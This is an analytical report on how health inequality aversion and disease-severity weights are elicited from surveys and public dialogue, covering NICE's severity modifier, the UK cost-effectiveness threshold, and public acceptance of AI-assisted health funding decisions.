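Vertex used an inequality aversion parameter of 11 in its analysis of exa-cel, the gene-editing therapy. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, estimated almost the same figure, 10.95, from an online survey with usable answers from 244 people. Respondents learned that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. They watched an animated debate between different points of view, then chose seven times between two health programmes, X and Y. X always gave the richest fifth seven more years and the poorest fifth three. Y always gave the richest fifth three more years, but its gain for the poorest fifth fell from eight years to two, one year at a time.

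The median respondent chose Y when it gave the poorest fifth four extra years, but switched to X when Y gave them three. The researchers assumed the two programmes were equally good at the midpoint, 3.5 years. There, X leaves the poorest fifth with 65 years and the richest with 81, while Y leaves them with 65.5 and 77. The median respondent therefore valued half a year for the poorest fifth as much as four years for the richest.

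To turn this into a parameter, an analyst looks for the value at which the Atkinson index rates both outcomes equally. For two groups of the same size, that means solving:

65^(1 − parameter) + 81^(1 − parameter) = 65.5^(1 − parameter) + 77^(1 − parameter)

An answer of 10.95 means that a small gain to the poorest fifth counts (74 ÷ 62)^10.95, or about 6.95, times as much as the same gain to the richest fifth.

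Robson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.95 to 10.95. It has no width because the questionnaire can only sort people into 15 categories, and the median stayed in the same one each time the researchers resampled the data. The estimate is less precise than the interval makes it look, since the next category down gives a weight of about 3.7 and the next one up gives infinity.

### The same parameter at a different gap

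NICE consulted *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 UK studies by McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019). Where possible, the review converts the results to weights for the same gap, 62 years against 74. The finite weights run from 1 to about 166. The highest comes from Dolan and Tsuchiya's interviews with 130 people in York, who compared life expectancies of 73 and 78 and never considered a 12-year gap.

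| | Gap in the questionnaire | Parameter | Weight at that gap | Weight at 62 v 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and Tsuchiya | 73 v 78 | 28.9 | 6.8 | 166 |
| Robson and colleagues | 62 v 74 | 10.95 | 6.95 | 6.95 |

The two studies found nearly the same weight at the gaps they asked about. Most of the difference between 7 and 166 comes from the formula, which assumes that people who give a weight of 6.8 when the gap is five years would give a far higher one when it is 12. They might, but they might instead have a rough sense that the poor should come first and give them about the same weight whatever the gap. Robson and colleagues suggest other reasons for the higher parameter in York: the face-to-face interviews may have encouraged people to sound more egalitarian, the response categories allowed more extreme answers, and participants did not watch a video first.

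*Inequality Aversion in Health*, a Norwegian study by Horn, Norheim and Barra, tested the assumption that the parameter measures a fixed attitude. People answered two sets of trade-offs with different starting levels of inequality. If the assumption held, each person's two sets of answers should have produced roughly the same number, but in 946 responses they did not convincingly agree. The pooled median was 3.52, which implies a weight of about 1.9 at the English gap. An AI system that applies one stored parameter to every disease will therefore produce weights for gaps its respondents never considered, using a formula that may not describe how they think.

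### Rich and poor, or two unnamed groups

The Norwegian questions covered differences in health but not income, which may be one reason for the lower figure. In the UK review, studies that compared people without mentioning social position also found lower weights. Two of them compared people who would otherwise die at 60 or 80, and found weights of 1.37 and 1.55 on a gain to those who would die younger. Another found weights of 3.1 and 3.5 for gaps of 14 and 24 QALYs in lifetime health, and one found 0.94, a very slight preference for the healthier person. When questionnaires described the groups as rich and poor, or as professional and unskilled, the weights that researchers could calculate were mostly 6.8 or more.

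The label may not explain the whole difference, because wording and method changed together. All four studies that used a series of choices like the one between X and Y described the groups by social class or wealth, while most studies that used other quantitative methods did not. Ali and colleagues (2017) set out to test framing effects with 135 people in a study of rich and poor groups. McNamara and colleagues report weights from that study that start at 6.8 and have no upper limit.

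People may have good reason to give different weights when a question is worded differently. For example, someone may give extra priority to poor people in bad health because they are worse off in two ways, and a questionnaire that leaves out poverty cannot measure that. But an agency then has to decide whether it wants a weight for bad health alone or for bad health combined with poverty.

Some answers are harder to reconcile. In one study in the review, 92% of respondents thought that a poor person and a rich person with the same disease should have equal priority for treatment, even though the poor person had a much shorter life expectancy. Only 8% favoured the poor person. Taken literally, this implies a weight of 1. NICE's Citizens Council, made up of 26 members of the public for this exercise, split 60% to 40% in favour of concentrating on the most disadvantaged, even if this somewhat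 reduced the health of the whole population. Yet in the same exercise, 83% agreed that NICE should concentrate resources where they would do most for the whole population.

People also seem to care less about inequality in quality of life than about inequality in length of life. McNamara and colleagues found this in a small number of studies, including one with 3,669 people. A QALY treats quality and length of life as interchangeable, so a weight from a survey about early death may not suit a painful condition that doesn't shorten life.

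### A median between two camps

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, put the seven choices to Americans, with healthy life expectancies of 58 and 72 years. The median weight was about seven again (7.2, or 6.4 with a different formula), although the gap was two years wider than in England. The answers behind it were very different:

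| Response type | What these people choose | England | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rich | The programme that widens the gap, even when it adds no more health in total | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Health maximiser | Whichever programme adds more health in total | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Weighted prioritarian | Less health in total to help the poorest, but only up to a point | 51.0% | 20.7% |
| Maximin | Whichever programme does more for the poorest | 3.5% | 4.3% |
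| Strict egalitarian | A smaller gap, even when the poorest gain nothing or lose by it | 27.0% | 40.9% |

In England, the median respondent belonged to the largest group. In the US, nearly three-quarters of people were at one of the two extremes, and only 35 of 440 gave the median answer, a weight of seven. Japan was in between, with 21.1% pro-rich and 39.5% strict egalitarian. A system that used the median weight for the US would follow a view that 8% of respondents expressed.

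The median can shift a lot because so few answers lie near it. If 15 of the 440 Americans had given the most pro-rich answer instead of the most egalitarian one, the median weight would have fallen to 3.8. If 22 had switched the other way, it would have become infinite. Using a mean wouldn't help, because strict egalitarian answers have no finite weight to average.

It's also unclear how many of the extreme answers were carefully considered. Of the 440 people, 286 chose the same programme all seven times, which is the quickest way through the questionnaire. The median weight was 7.2 among those who spent at least five minutes on the survey, not counting its three-minute video, 3.8 among those who spent at least ten, and 2.6 among those who spent at least 15. People who took longer may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that more thought lowers the weight. Shimamoto and colleagues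 note that another American study, which screened respondents more strictly, also had a weighted prioritarian median but found no such polarisation.

The American survey had 965 participants, but the researchers could use the answers of only 440. The rest gave answers that fitted none of the 15 categories, for example by switching back and forth between the programmes. The published weight therefore leaves out more than half of the participants, and nobody knows what they would have said if they had found the task easier. The English survey had a similar problem.

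### What people choose after a video

Researchers made the English video because so many people in earlier studies had given strict egalitarian answers. They suspected that some respondents focused on the gap and overlooked the health that both groups would lose. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, tested two remedies with 60 members of the public in York. Half answered on paper, and half used an interactive version with a slider that showed how each choice affected total health and inequality. Everyone then watched the video, in which characters argued for different principles, and answered again.

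Among people who answered on paper, 75.9% gave a strict egalitarian or maximin answer before the video and 20.7% did afterwards. Among those who used the slider, only 23.3% gave such an answer before the video, and the video made little difference to this group. Before the video, 26.7% of slider users were pro-rich, compared with none of the paper group.

The median weight was 7.0 on paper after the video and 2.6 with the slider, which correspond to parameters of 10.9 and 5.4. A difference this large can change which policy an analyst recommends. Robson and colleagues compare two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder gains 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, while one targeted at poorer areas gains 3,850 but reduces inequality. The targeted reminder is better only if the parameter is above 8. An analyst would therefore recommend the targeted reminder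 based on the paper questionnaire and the universal one based on the slider.

The study can't establish whether the answers people gave after learning more were their real views. The egalitarian character in the video was labelled "Socialist", which may have put some people off, and the "pragmatic" character, who favoured a compromise, spoke last and longest. The slider started at the pro-rich end, which may have drawn answers towards it. Cookson and colleagues acknowledge all this and don't claim that the later answers are closer to people's real views. They do show that many strict egalitarian answers were not firm convictions, since one short video changed them. The same difficulty arises whenever people change their views in a longer discussion, as in NICE's public dialogue on severe disease.

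### How much more should severe illness count?

NICE lacked evidence on public preferences when it set its severity weights, and the Office of Health Economics has tried to supply it. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 990 people for *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. The industry body ABPI, which wants lower severity cut-offs, commissioned and paid for the study.

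The survey used a person trade-off, which measures priority in numbers of patients. Respondents imagined that the health system could treat only one of two groups of 100 people, all aged 45. One group stood to lose 20% of its future health, and the other stood to lose more. Everyone treated would gain the equivalent of 2 QALYs. After each choice, the questionnaire added patients to the group the respondent had turned down, until the respondent considered the two groups equally deserving. Someone who was indifferent between treating 100 severely ill patients and 150 less ill ones gave the severely ill patients a weight of 1.5. Each respondent did this for six levels of severity.

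| Proportional shortfall | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight, by proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

In a separate task, respondents said on average that "severe" starts at 48% and "very severe" at 64%, far below NICE's cut-offs of 85% and 95%. The median weights level off at about the point where "very severe" begins. Hayes and colleagues conclude that NICE's modifier does not match public preferences well. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026), the version published in *Value in Health*, reports the same main results but adds that further research is needed to confirm the interpretation, especially for patients of other ages.

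The comparison makes NICE look somewhat less generous than it is. A 45-year-old who loses 75% of their future health would probably also lose about 12 discounted QALYs, and could then get a weight of 1.2 for absolute shortfall. The survey could not test this because it did not discount future health.

The choice of comparison group matters more. All the weights are relative to patients who lose 20% of their future health, but the people who lose care when the NHS funds a new drug may be much sicker than that. Treatment B, the hypothetical treatment for a severe condition, gains 400 QALYs for its patients, while others lose 533. If B's patients have a 95% shortfall and the others have a 20% shortfall, the median weights turn B's net loss into a gain of 111 weighted QALYs. If the others have a 50% shortfall, their losses have a weight of 1.56 and B has a net loss of 188 weighted QALYs. The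 survey therefore supports giving priority to severe illness over mild illness, but gives much less reason to favour the most severe illness over other serious illness.

The order of the questions also affected the size of the weights. In early interviews, the questions started with mild conditions, and many people reached the highest permitted weight at only moderate severity. The final version started with the most severe condition, which tended to keep later answers lower. Hayes and colleagues call the two orders equally valid and consider their results conservative for this reason. They may be right, but reversing the order could have produced noticeably different weights from the same public. An earlier international review they cite found that severity weights were typically 2 to 3 but ranged from below 1 to over 100.

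The ABPI funded the report, which is a reason to check its design and interpretation, although the report discloses the funding and publishes the questions. Some of the weaknesses don't favour the industry. People who failed a comprehension check or answered very quickly gave lower weights, so removing them would have raised the median. But 61% of the sample had higher education, compared with 34% of the population.

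### Asking the same people again

*Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same questions on another day with nothing else changed, which none of these surveys did. In the study, 220 people in Germany completed the survey twice, two weeks apart. The OPUF method uses swing weights to build a personal set of values for each respondent. Respondents weighted nine aspects of quality of life, such as pain, loneliness and mobility, rather than severity or equity.

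Only 42% of people put the same aspect at the top in both surveys. Agreement between a person's two swing weights was poor for five of the nine aspects and moderate for the other four. But the average loss of quality of life that the group attached to each problem differed by only 0.004 between the surveys, on the scale used for QALYs. People were more consistent in simple choices than in numerical ratings. When asked whether the worst possible state was better or worse than being dead, 83% gave the same answer both times.

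This is encouraging for national value sets but worrying for multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). A committee of a dozen people who set swing weights once averages far fewer answers than a survey of 220, so errors are less likely to cancel out. Moolla and colleagues can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the method, the number of dimensions or the lack of an interviewer. They also excluded people who gave several illogical answers, so people may be less consistent than the results suggest.

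Choices about patients show a similar pattern. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in ways such as how many years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

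When nearly everyone agreed on who should get a kidney, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer in 10% to 18% of responses, on average. The two studies analysed small samples of 19 and 52 people, and only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent. People were least stable when they judged the patients' claims to be close. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste is not an obvious cause.

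Close calls are also the cases that reveal a person's weights. Knowing that someone would give the kidney to a patient who gains 20 years rather than one who gains one year tells us little about how many years they would give up to help a patient who has waited longer. An analyst has to find the point where the person hesitates, and answers are least reliable at that point.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. Even if a person had followed a fixed rule perfectly, their two models would have agreed on only about 88% of pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to learn the rule exactly. Judging by these models, people were still surprisingly inconsistent from one day to the next.

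Averaging may not settle close cases either. In one close case, 52.9% of responses favoured one patient, but individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time, so the same 52 people could easily have produced a majority for the other patient on another day.

A systematic review of 115 studies of trade-offs between equity and efficiency provides more favourable evidence. Of the 23 studies that assessed validity or reliability, 19 reported high or acceptable results. Ten studies tested for framing and similar effects, and five found no significant ones. These results rule out random answering. But only nine of the 115 studies assessed reliability, and the most common test of validity was whether the results matched the researchers' expectations. A survey can pass that test by showing that people favour the worse-off, whether the weight it finds is 2 or 7.

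### Noise or learning

Someone who changes an answer after thinking about kidney patients for two weeks may have learned what matters to them rather than made an error. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale to see whether they could distinguish such learning from error. Among the 404 people they analysed, who had completed three to five sessions, answers to the repeated questions changed between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question.

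The researchers then examined how each person's apparent decision rule changed. Many of the more stable participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. Others kept using many features in much the same way but gave different answers to the repeated questions. The largest group, 153 people, changed both their answers and the importance they gave to each feature.

Each pattern has at least two explanations. People who simplify their rule may have worked out what they care about, or they may be tired of reading eight facts about each patient. People who keep changing their priorities may not have formed a view yet, or may want to judge each case on its own merits. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone, even over several weeks, which explanation is right for a given person. Researchers would also have to ask people why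 they changed.

For the 153 people whose answers were least stable, a small neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. For GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time. Newer models may learn faster from fewer answers, and they may have inconsistencies of their own, but no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would give differently tomorrow. A system trained on such answers should average over changes that are noise, but give more weight to later answers when the changes come from learning. Otherwise it will either follow a passing mood or hold people to a view they have abandoned.

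### What one survey can support

A developer who builds Robson and colleagues' results into an AI system for funding decisions can accurately say that 244 people in England answered an online questionnaire after watching a video, and that the median answer implies a weight of about seven when one group can expect 62 healthy years and the other 74. The survey also supports the broader claim that many people would give up some total health to help those who are worse off, as do most of the other studies. It does not show that the British public values a poor person's health seven times as much as a rich person's.

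Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If the lost health is shared equally, Treatment C breaks even at a parameter of about 2.1 when it costs £12,800 per patient, and at about 6.2 when it costs £14,400.

| Source of the parameter | Parameter | C at £12,800 | C at £14,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, no mention of income | 3.52 | Fund | Reject |
| York, slider | 5.4 | Fund | Reject |
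| US, seven choices | 9.1 | Fund | Fund |
| England, seven choices | 10.95 | Fund | Fund |

At the higher price, the decision depends on which questionnaire the developer used. A single survey can't show this, because its confidence interval accounts for the chance involved in who was sampled but not for how they were asked.

A weight for one person needs even more caution. After a single session, a system can report what a committee member chose, but it has no evidence that the member would choose the same way next week. Repeating the hardest questions on another day would provide some. If the answers differ, only the member can say whether they made a mistake, changed their mind or never had a firm view.

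## Do the public and other affected groups accept the weights?

Whatever weight an agency chooses, some people would have preferred another, so it also matters whether they accept the result. They may accept part of it. METUPUK, a group for people with metastatic breast cancer, supports the severity modifier in principle but objects to its current form and to NICE's refusal in 2024 to recommend the breast cancer drug Enhertu.

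People can accept or reject at least four things: the principle that severe illness deserves priority, the weight NICE gives it, the procedure a committee uses to apply that weight, and the decision about a particular drug. A survey in which most people favour the severely ill is evidence that they accept the principle, but not that they would accept a weight of 1.7 or that a patient would accept a refusal after a fair hearing.

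### When should people accept a decision they dislike?

The best-known answer is "accountability for reasonableness", a theory that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed in 1997. They argued that reasonable people disagree about how to ration care, and that no shared principle is precise enough to settle the matter. Most people care about both total health and the needs of the sickest, for example, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. A health system therefore needs a procedure that all sides can regard as fair. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions:

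| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Publicity | The body publishes its decisions and its reasons |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would consider those reasons relevant to meeting health needs with limited money |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and the body can change it |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure the body meets the other three conditions |

NICE has drawn on this theory for many years and follows much of it. It publishes its reasons, and appeals can succeed. Breast Cancer Now's *Setting the bar too high* (2025) describes a drug combination for myeloma, a blood cancer, that NICE approved for temporary funding in 2020 under the end-of-life rule. In its 2024 review, NICE applied the severity modifier instead and found the treatment too expensive. The manufacturer and a patient charity appealed on grounds of fairness and won, so NICE had to reconsider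 the treatment.

NICE does less well on publicity, because the prices that companies offer are usually confidential. Its severity weights also only partly meet the relevance condition. Fair-minded people could accept a limited budget as a reason to cap the total extra weight at its old level, but the cap is not a reason to give the most severe conditions a weight of 1.7 rather than 1.5.

Critics of the theory say that "relevant to fair-minded people" is too vague to exclude many reasons, and that whoever decides who counts as fair-minded has a lot of power. Fair procedures can also lead to opposite results. NICE refused Enhertu for a group of patients and Scotland's agency approved it for the same group, yet both agencies could meet all four conditions. Daniels and Sabin can reply that a fair procedure gives the losers a good reason to accept an outcome, even though it doesn't guarantee that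 the outcome is right.

Unequal power is a more serious problem. Gibson, Martin and Singer, who studied priority setting in hospitals, proposed a fifth condition in 2005, that organisations should reduce differences in power between participants. In health technology assessment the biggest difference is between patients who want a new drug and patients who would lose care to pay for it. Breast Cancer Now collected 300,000 signatures for Enhertu, but the unknown patients who would lose care couldn't organise a petition or an appeal.

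### NICE's public dialogue

One way to represent these missing patients is to explain the trade-off to members of the public and ask what they think. In 2025 NICE commissioned a research company, The Social Agency, to do this for severity. According to NICE's final report, the company recruited 30 people, of whom 23 completed all four workshops between July and September, spending ten hours in discussion. Participants ranked six conditions by severity, questioned experts who disagreed about the modifier, and acted as a NICE committee. In the last workshop they debated draft statements of the public's priorities.

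Most participants accepted from the start that severe illness deserves priority, though a minority thought this unfair to everyone else. Participants also preferred the severity modifier to the old end-of-life rule, because it covers more conditions and because many doubted the value of extending life by a few weeks or months for people near death. Some thought such patients would rather have good palliative care.

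Participants liked the numbers much less. They found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary and could not understand how NICE had arrived at 1.2 and 1.7. Some asked why there was no sliding scale. Participants disagreed on whether the modifier should be more generous, and found it hard to discuss specific changes beyond "higher" or "lower".

Many participants became less comfortable with giving extra weight to severe illness once they learned about opportunity cost. Hardly any had realised that the NHS must take the money for a new treatment from other care, which moderators demonstrated with Lego bricks. Some wanted the money to go wherever it would do the most good, and others thought people shouldn't lose care because their condition was less severe. By the end, many wanted NICE to use the severity modifier sparingly, for highly effective treatments. Participants were also surprised that NICE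 doesn't know whose care a new treatment will displace, and some thought it couldn't make an ethical decision without knowing.

Some participants suggested raising NICE's standard threshold so that fewer treatments would need the modifier. This was inconsistent with their worry about displaced care, because a higher threshold would displace more of it. The organisers had explained the threshold only briefly, so the suggestion is weak evidence of support for the increase the government announced a few months later.

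In the committee exercise, 24 participants gave priority scores to hypothetical treatments for four conditions:

| Condition | Average priority score | NICE's severity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Sickle cell disease | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Asthma | 7.0 | 1 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 4.9 | 1.2 |

The asthma treatment scored far higher than the pancreatic cancer treatment, even though NICE's rule gives extra weight only to the cancer. This doesn't mean that participants would value a QALY less for a cancer patient, because the cancer treatment extended life by only two months, and a cost-effectiveness analysis already accounts for the size of the gain. Many also favoured the asthma treatment because it would help so many people, though it would probably displace more care too. Many favoured the treatment for spinal muscular atrophy because its patients were young children,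 and marked down the cancer treatment because most of its patients were over 70. But when participants discussed age directly, they could not agree on whether NICE should consider it.

Participants strongly supported giving extra weight to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe, which the modifier does not do. Most also wanted NICE to consider the burden on carers and on the NHS.

### Disagreement over disadvantaged groups

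Most participants opposed extra severity weight for conditions that particularly affect disadvantaged groups. Some thought NICE should treat everyone equally, and several said other parts of government should deal with social inequality. More often, participants feared a public backlash if NICE seemed to favour some groups. A few younger participants from minority ethnic backgrounds strongly disagreed. They considered the extra weight essential to fair healthcare and thought the others knew too little about how some conditions affect minority groups.

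Knowledge of the disease did seem to make a difference. Several participants with African or Caribbean family backgrounds already knew people with sickle cell disease and argued that it was very severe, while others often assumed at first that it was not. But the disagreement can't have been simply between white and minority ethnic participants, because 12 of the 23 who finished were from minority ethnic groups and only a few of those 12 argued so strongly that the disease was very severe.

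NICE notes that anti-immigration protests were taking place across the UK at the time, and that it is unclear whether people would have opposed the idea as much in a calmer period. The question was also about the severity modifier, so the answers don't show that people reject every adjustment for inequality. A majority of NICE's Citizens Council had favoured concentrating on the most disadvantaged.

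### How much can 23 people show?

A group of 23 can reveal reasons and objections that a questionnaire would miss, but it cannot show how common they are in England. No white participants from outside Britain completed the process. People at the end of life could not reasonably take part in weeks of workshops, so the people with most at stake were missing from the group that doubted the value of a few extra months. NICE also says this method cannot identify what the weights should be.

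The participants' feedback was mostly good. Of the 20 who completed the final questionnaire, 17 agreed that the workshops felt fair and balanced, but only 10 agreed that their views would make a difference to NICE's decisions. Some wanted more time, and one complained that the organisers had left out so much to simplify the subject that the hard questions were almost impossible to answer.

NICE plans no immediate changes to the modifier, so the sceptics have so far been right about their influence. It will use the dialogue to design a large, representative survey to test whether the present weights match public values and how preferences depend on the size and type of health gain. NICE will also explore whether the modifier could cover prevention, and wants better research on which social groups lose care. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says the main phase of the survey study began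 in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027.

### Is the severity modifier too strict?

Cancer charities don't want to wait that long. Breast Cancer Now calls for lower cut-offs now and a sliding scale later. It also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to drop the requirement that the modifier cost no more than the end-of-life rule did. Its main example is Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer, which could give about 1,000 people a year in England an extra six months on average. Under the old rule it would probably have qualified for a weight of about 1.7, but it received 1.2.

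The charity's report uses a fictional patient, Anne, to show what the lower weight means for price. Her proportional shortfall is 93%, just below the 95% needed for the higher weight, and a new drug for her cancer costs £45,000 per QALY. The limit was £36,000 with the lower weight of 1.2 and £51,000 with the higher weight of 1.7, so the drug was too expensive only with the lower weight. Since the threshold rose in April 2026, the limit with the lower weight has been £42,000, so Anne's drug would still be too expensive but would need a much smaller discount.

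NICE blames the price, saying that the companies selling Enhertu never offered it at one that would have made it good value. It adds that Enhertu was the only breast cancer drug it had been unable to recommend in six years, after 21 positive decisions. METUPUK points out that only two of the 21 came under the severity modifier, so most of them are not evidence of how the new rule works.

NICE also reports that 84.4% of decisions that used the severity modifier were positive, compared with 82.7% under the end-of-life rule. This difference is very small. NICE had used the modifier in 32 decisions by July 2024, so 84.4% means 27 were positive, and one more refusal would have put the new rule behind the old one. The rates also exclude drugs that companies withdraw or never submit. Breast Cancer Now cites a finding that companies or NICE ended 23% of 210 cancer appraisals before NICE made a recommendation,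 and that the most common published reason was that the drug was unlikely to be cost-effective. The charity accepts that the modifier is only one of several causes.

NICE's explanation also contains an error that favours its own rule. NICE says that the modifier has not displaced existing treatments because it has been cost neutral, but cost neutrality means only that displacement has not increased.

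The drug industry relies mainly on a survey it commissioned from the Office of Health Economics, in which people put the start of "severe" and "very severe" illness far below NICE's cut-offs. ABPI's *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* adds that a more generous modifier need not cost the NHS more, because companies repay spending on branded medicines above an agreed limit. This argument is now weaker because the government has since cut the repayment rate for newer medicines from 23% to 14.5% and promised to adjust the agreement when the threshold changes.

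All three sides have interests in this dispute. ABPI's members would earn more from a higher weight. pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down* gives an estimate of $5 billion for Enhertu's peak annual sales. Breast Cancer Now's job is to represent people with one disease, though it says it accepts no industry money for its policy and campaign work, and it also presses companies to lower their prices. NICE is defending a rule it designed.

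The charities have shown that many patients near death get less priority than before and that NICE has no good evidence for its exact cut-offs, but they have not shown that the public wants to restore that priority. Participants in NICE's dialogue tended to want less emphasis on extending life in advanced cancer, even though the survey suggests that the public would give priority to more conditions. Lower cut-offs could satisfy the survey respondents and still disappoint the dialogue participants if most of the extra money went to cancer drugs with small benefits.

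### How ministers raised the threshold

NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold affects every appraisal, and it was raised without any comparable effort to find out what the public thought. The government announced the increase on 1 December 2025 as part of a trade agreement with the United States, which in return would let UK medicines enter the US free of tariffs for three years.

At the time, only NICE's board could change the threshold, and it had to base any change on health and social care. Eight days after the announcement, the government began consulting on whether ministers should have the power to set the threshold themselves, a power they had already promised to use. The new regulations came into force on 24 March 2026, and the threshold rose in April.

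Most of the 203 respondents were unhappy with the plans, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). The plans included removing NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers direct, which 76% opposed. Many feared political interference. 57% disagreed that ministers' power to direct changes should be limited to the standard threshold, but this figure is hard to interpret because some of them wanted ministers to have no power, while many businesses wanted them to have more. Gene People (2026), a charity for people with genetic conditions, accepted a limited power but asked for evidence and proper consultation with patients before ministers used it. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't measure public opinion.

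The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new medicines, and that elected ministers should make this choice and answer for it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) adds that ministers can consider trade and economic growth, which are outside NICE's remit. NICE still decides on individual treatments. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, agreed that government should decide the level of health spending.

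The argument is strong, but voters can hold ministers to account only if they know what losses the decision causes. The Department's assessment of the new power did not quantify health effects, on the grounds that these would arise only when ministers used the power. By July 2026 ministers had used it, but the Department had still not published its assessment of the trade deal.

In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, outside researchers Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate that the deal will cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths. The estimate covers the whole deal, including a promise to double spending on new medicines as a share of national income, not just the threshold. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* replies that the estimate leaves out the health that new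 medicines produce and the fall in their prices when patents expire. It also applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

These are good reasons not to treat 229,000 as a net effect, but they don't show that the loss is small. NICE already recommends about 90% of the medicines it evaluates, and it expects the higher threshold to add only three to five a year. Much of the extra money may therefore go on higher prices for drugs that patients would have received anyway. The industry is more optimistic. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an ABPI estimate from November. In April, AstraZeneca announced £300 million of investment in the UK, which its chief executive and the Prime Minister attributed to the new pricing arrangement. Cross and colleagues and their critics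 at least agree that the Department should publish its assessment.

The Department told NICE's board in May 2026 that it had no plans to raise the threshold again, but the trade deal provides for a government-industry working group to make further changes by January 2029. NICE's current chief executive, Jonathan Benger, has said that more increases would bring diminishing returns, as Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (2026) reports.

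### Ministers, experts, surveys and citizens

Each of these groups has a claim to decide part of the question, and none has a good claim to decide all of it.

| | Claim to authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elected ministers | Voters can remove them | They may favour an industry or hide the costs |
| Expert committees | They know the evidence and must give reasons | Expertise doesn't entitle them to choose society's values |
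| Surveys | They can represent the whole population | Answers depend heavily on the question |
| Deliberating citizens | They have time to understand what others lose | They are few, and organisers choose what they learn |

Ministers have the best claim to set the health budget, since they also raise the taxes. They have a weaker claim to set severity weights, but already have a lot of influence over them. The Department limits how much priority severe illness can get by refusing to let the severity modifier cost more, and it has never had to defend a particular weight in public. Participants in NICE's dialogue were reassured that experts, not politicians, examined the evidence on each treatment.

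Surveys and deliberation can check each other. If people choose a weight of 1.7 in a questionnaire and abandon it after an hour's discussion of displaced care, NICE should hesitate to use it. If a small group reaches a firm conclusion that a large survey contradicts, the organisers may have recruited an unusual group or steered it. NICE's dialogue and its forthcoming survey could work this way, although there is no plan to ask a group of citizens whether they would accept the survey's results.

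### Would people accept decisions made with AI?

An AI system changes the procedure even if the weights stay the same. Experiments suggest that people mind much less when the system advises than when it decides. Across nine studies, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that people disliked machines making moral choices in medicine and other fields, even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion but did not remove it.

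Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people about decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. People tended to see decisions by the AI system alone as the least legitimate. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and the results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

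Some safeguards increase acceptance more than others. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2023) tested reactions to decisions by companies' algorithms. Telling people about the algorithm or carrying out an impact assessment generally made little difference. An appeal process made bad outcomes more acceptable, which fits Daniels and Sabin's third condition, but most of that benefit disappeared when the algorithm used arbitrary or morally dubious factors. If patients see a cut-off of 95% as arbitrary, the right to appeal may not lead them to accept an AI system that applies it.

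These experiments used hypothetical cases, predate today's AI systems, and did not involve a body like NICE. People who now use AI every day may trust its advice more, or may have seen enough mistakes to trust it less. NICE's dialogue did not cover AI, but it suggests that people could either support or oppose using it. Some participants worried that emotions would influence committee members and wanted the process to be as objective as possible, which might make an AI system attractive. Participants also valued committee members' ability to question the evidence and ask for more, and might object if an AI system made that harder.

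## What priorities do language models apply when asked to allocate resources?

A language model's advice reflects priorities even when people make the final decision. Researchers have tried to identify these priorities, usually by asking models to choose between two patients, two households or two courses of care. These experiments show how models behave when values conflict and how easily their answers can change. None of them reproduces a NICE appraisal, so they can't show how much weight a model would give to severity at £30,000 per QALY.

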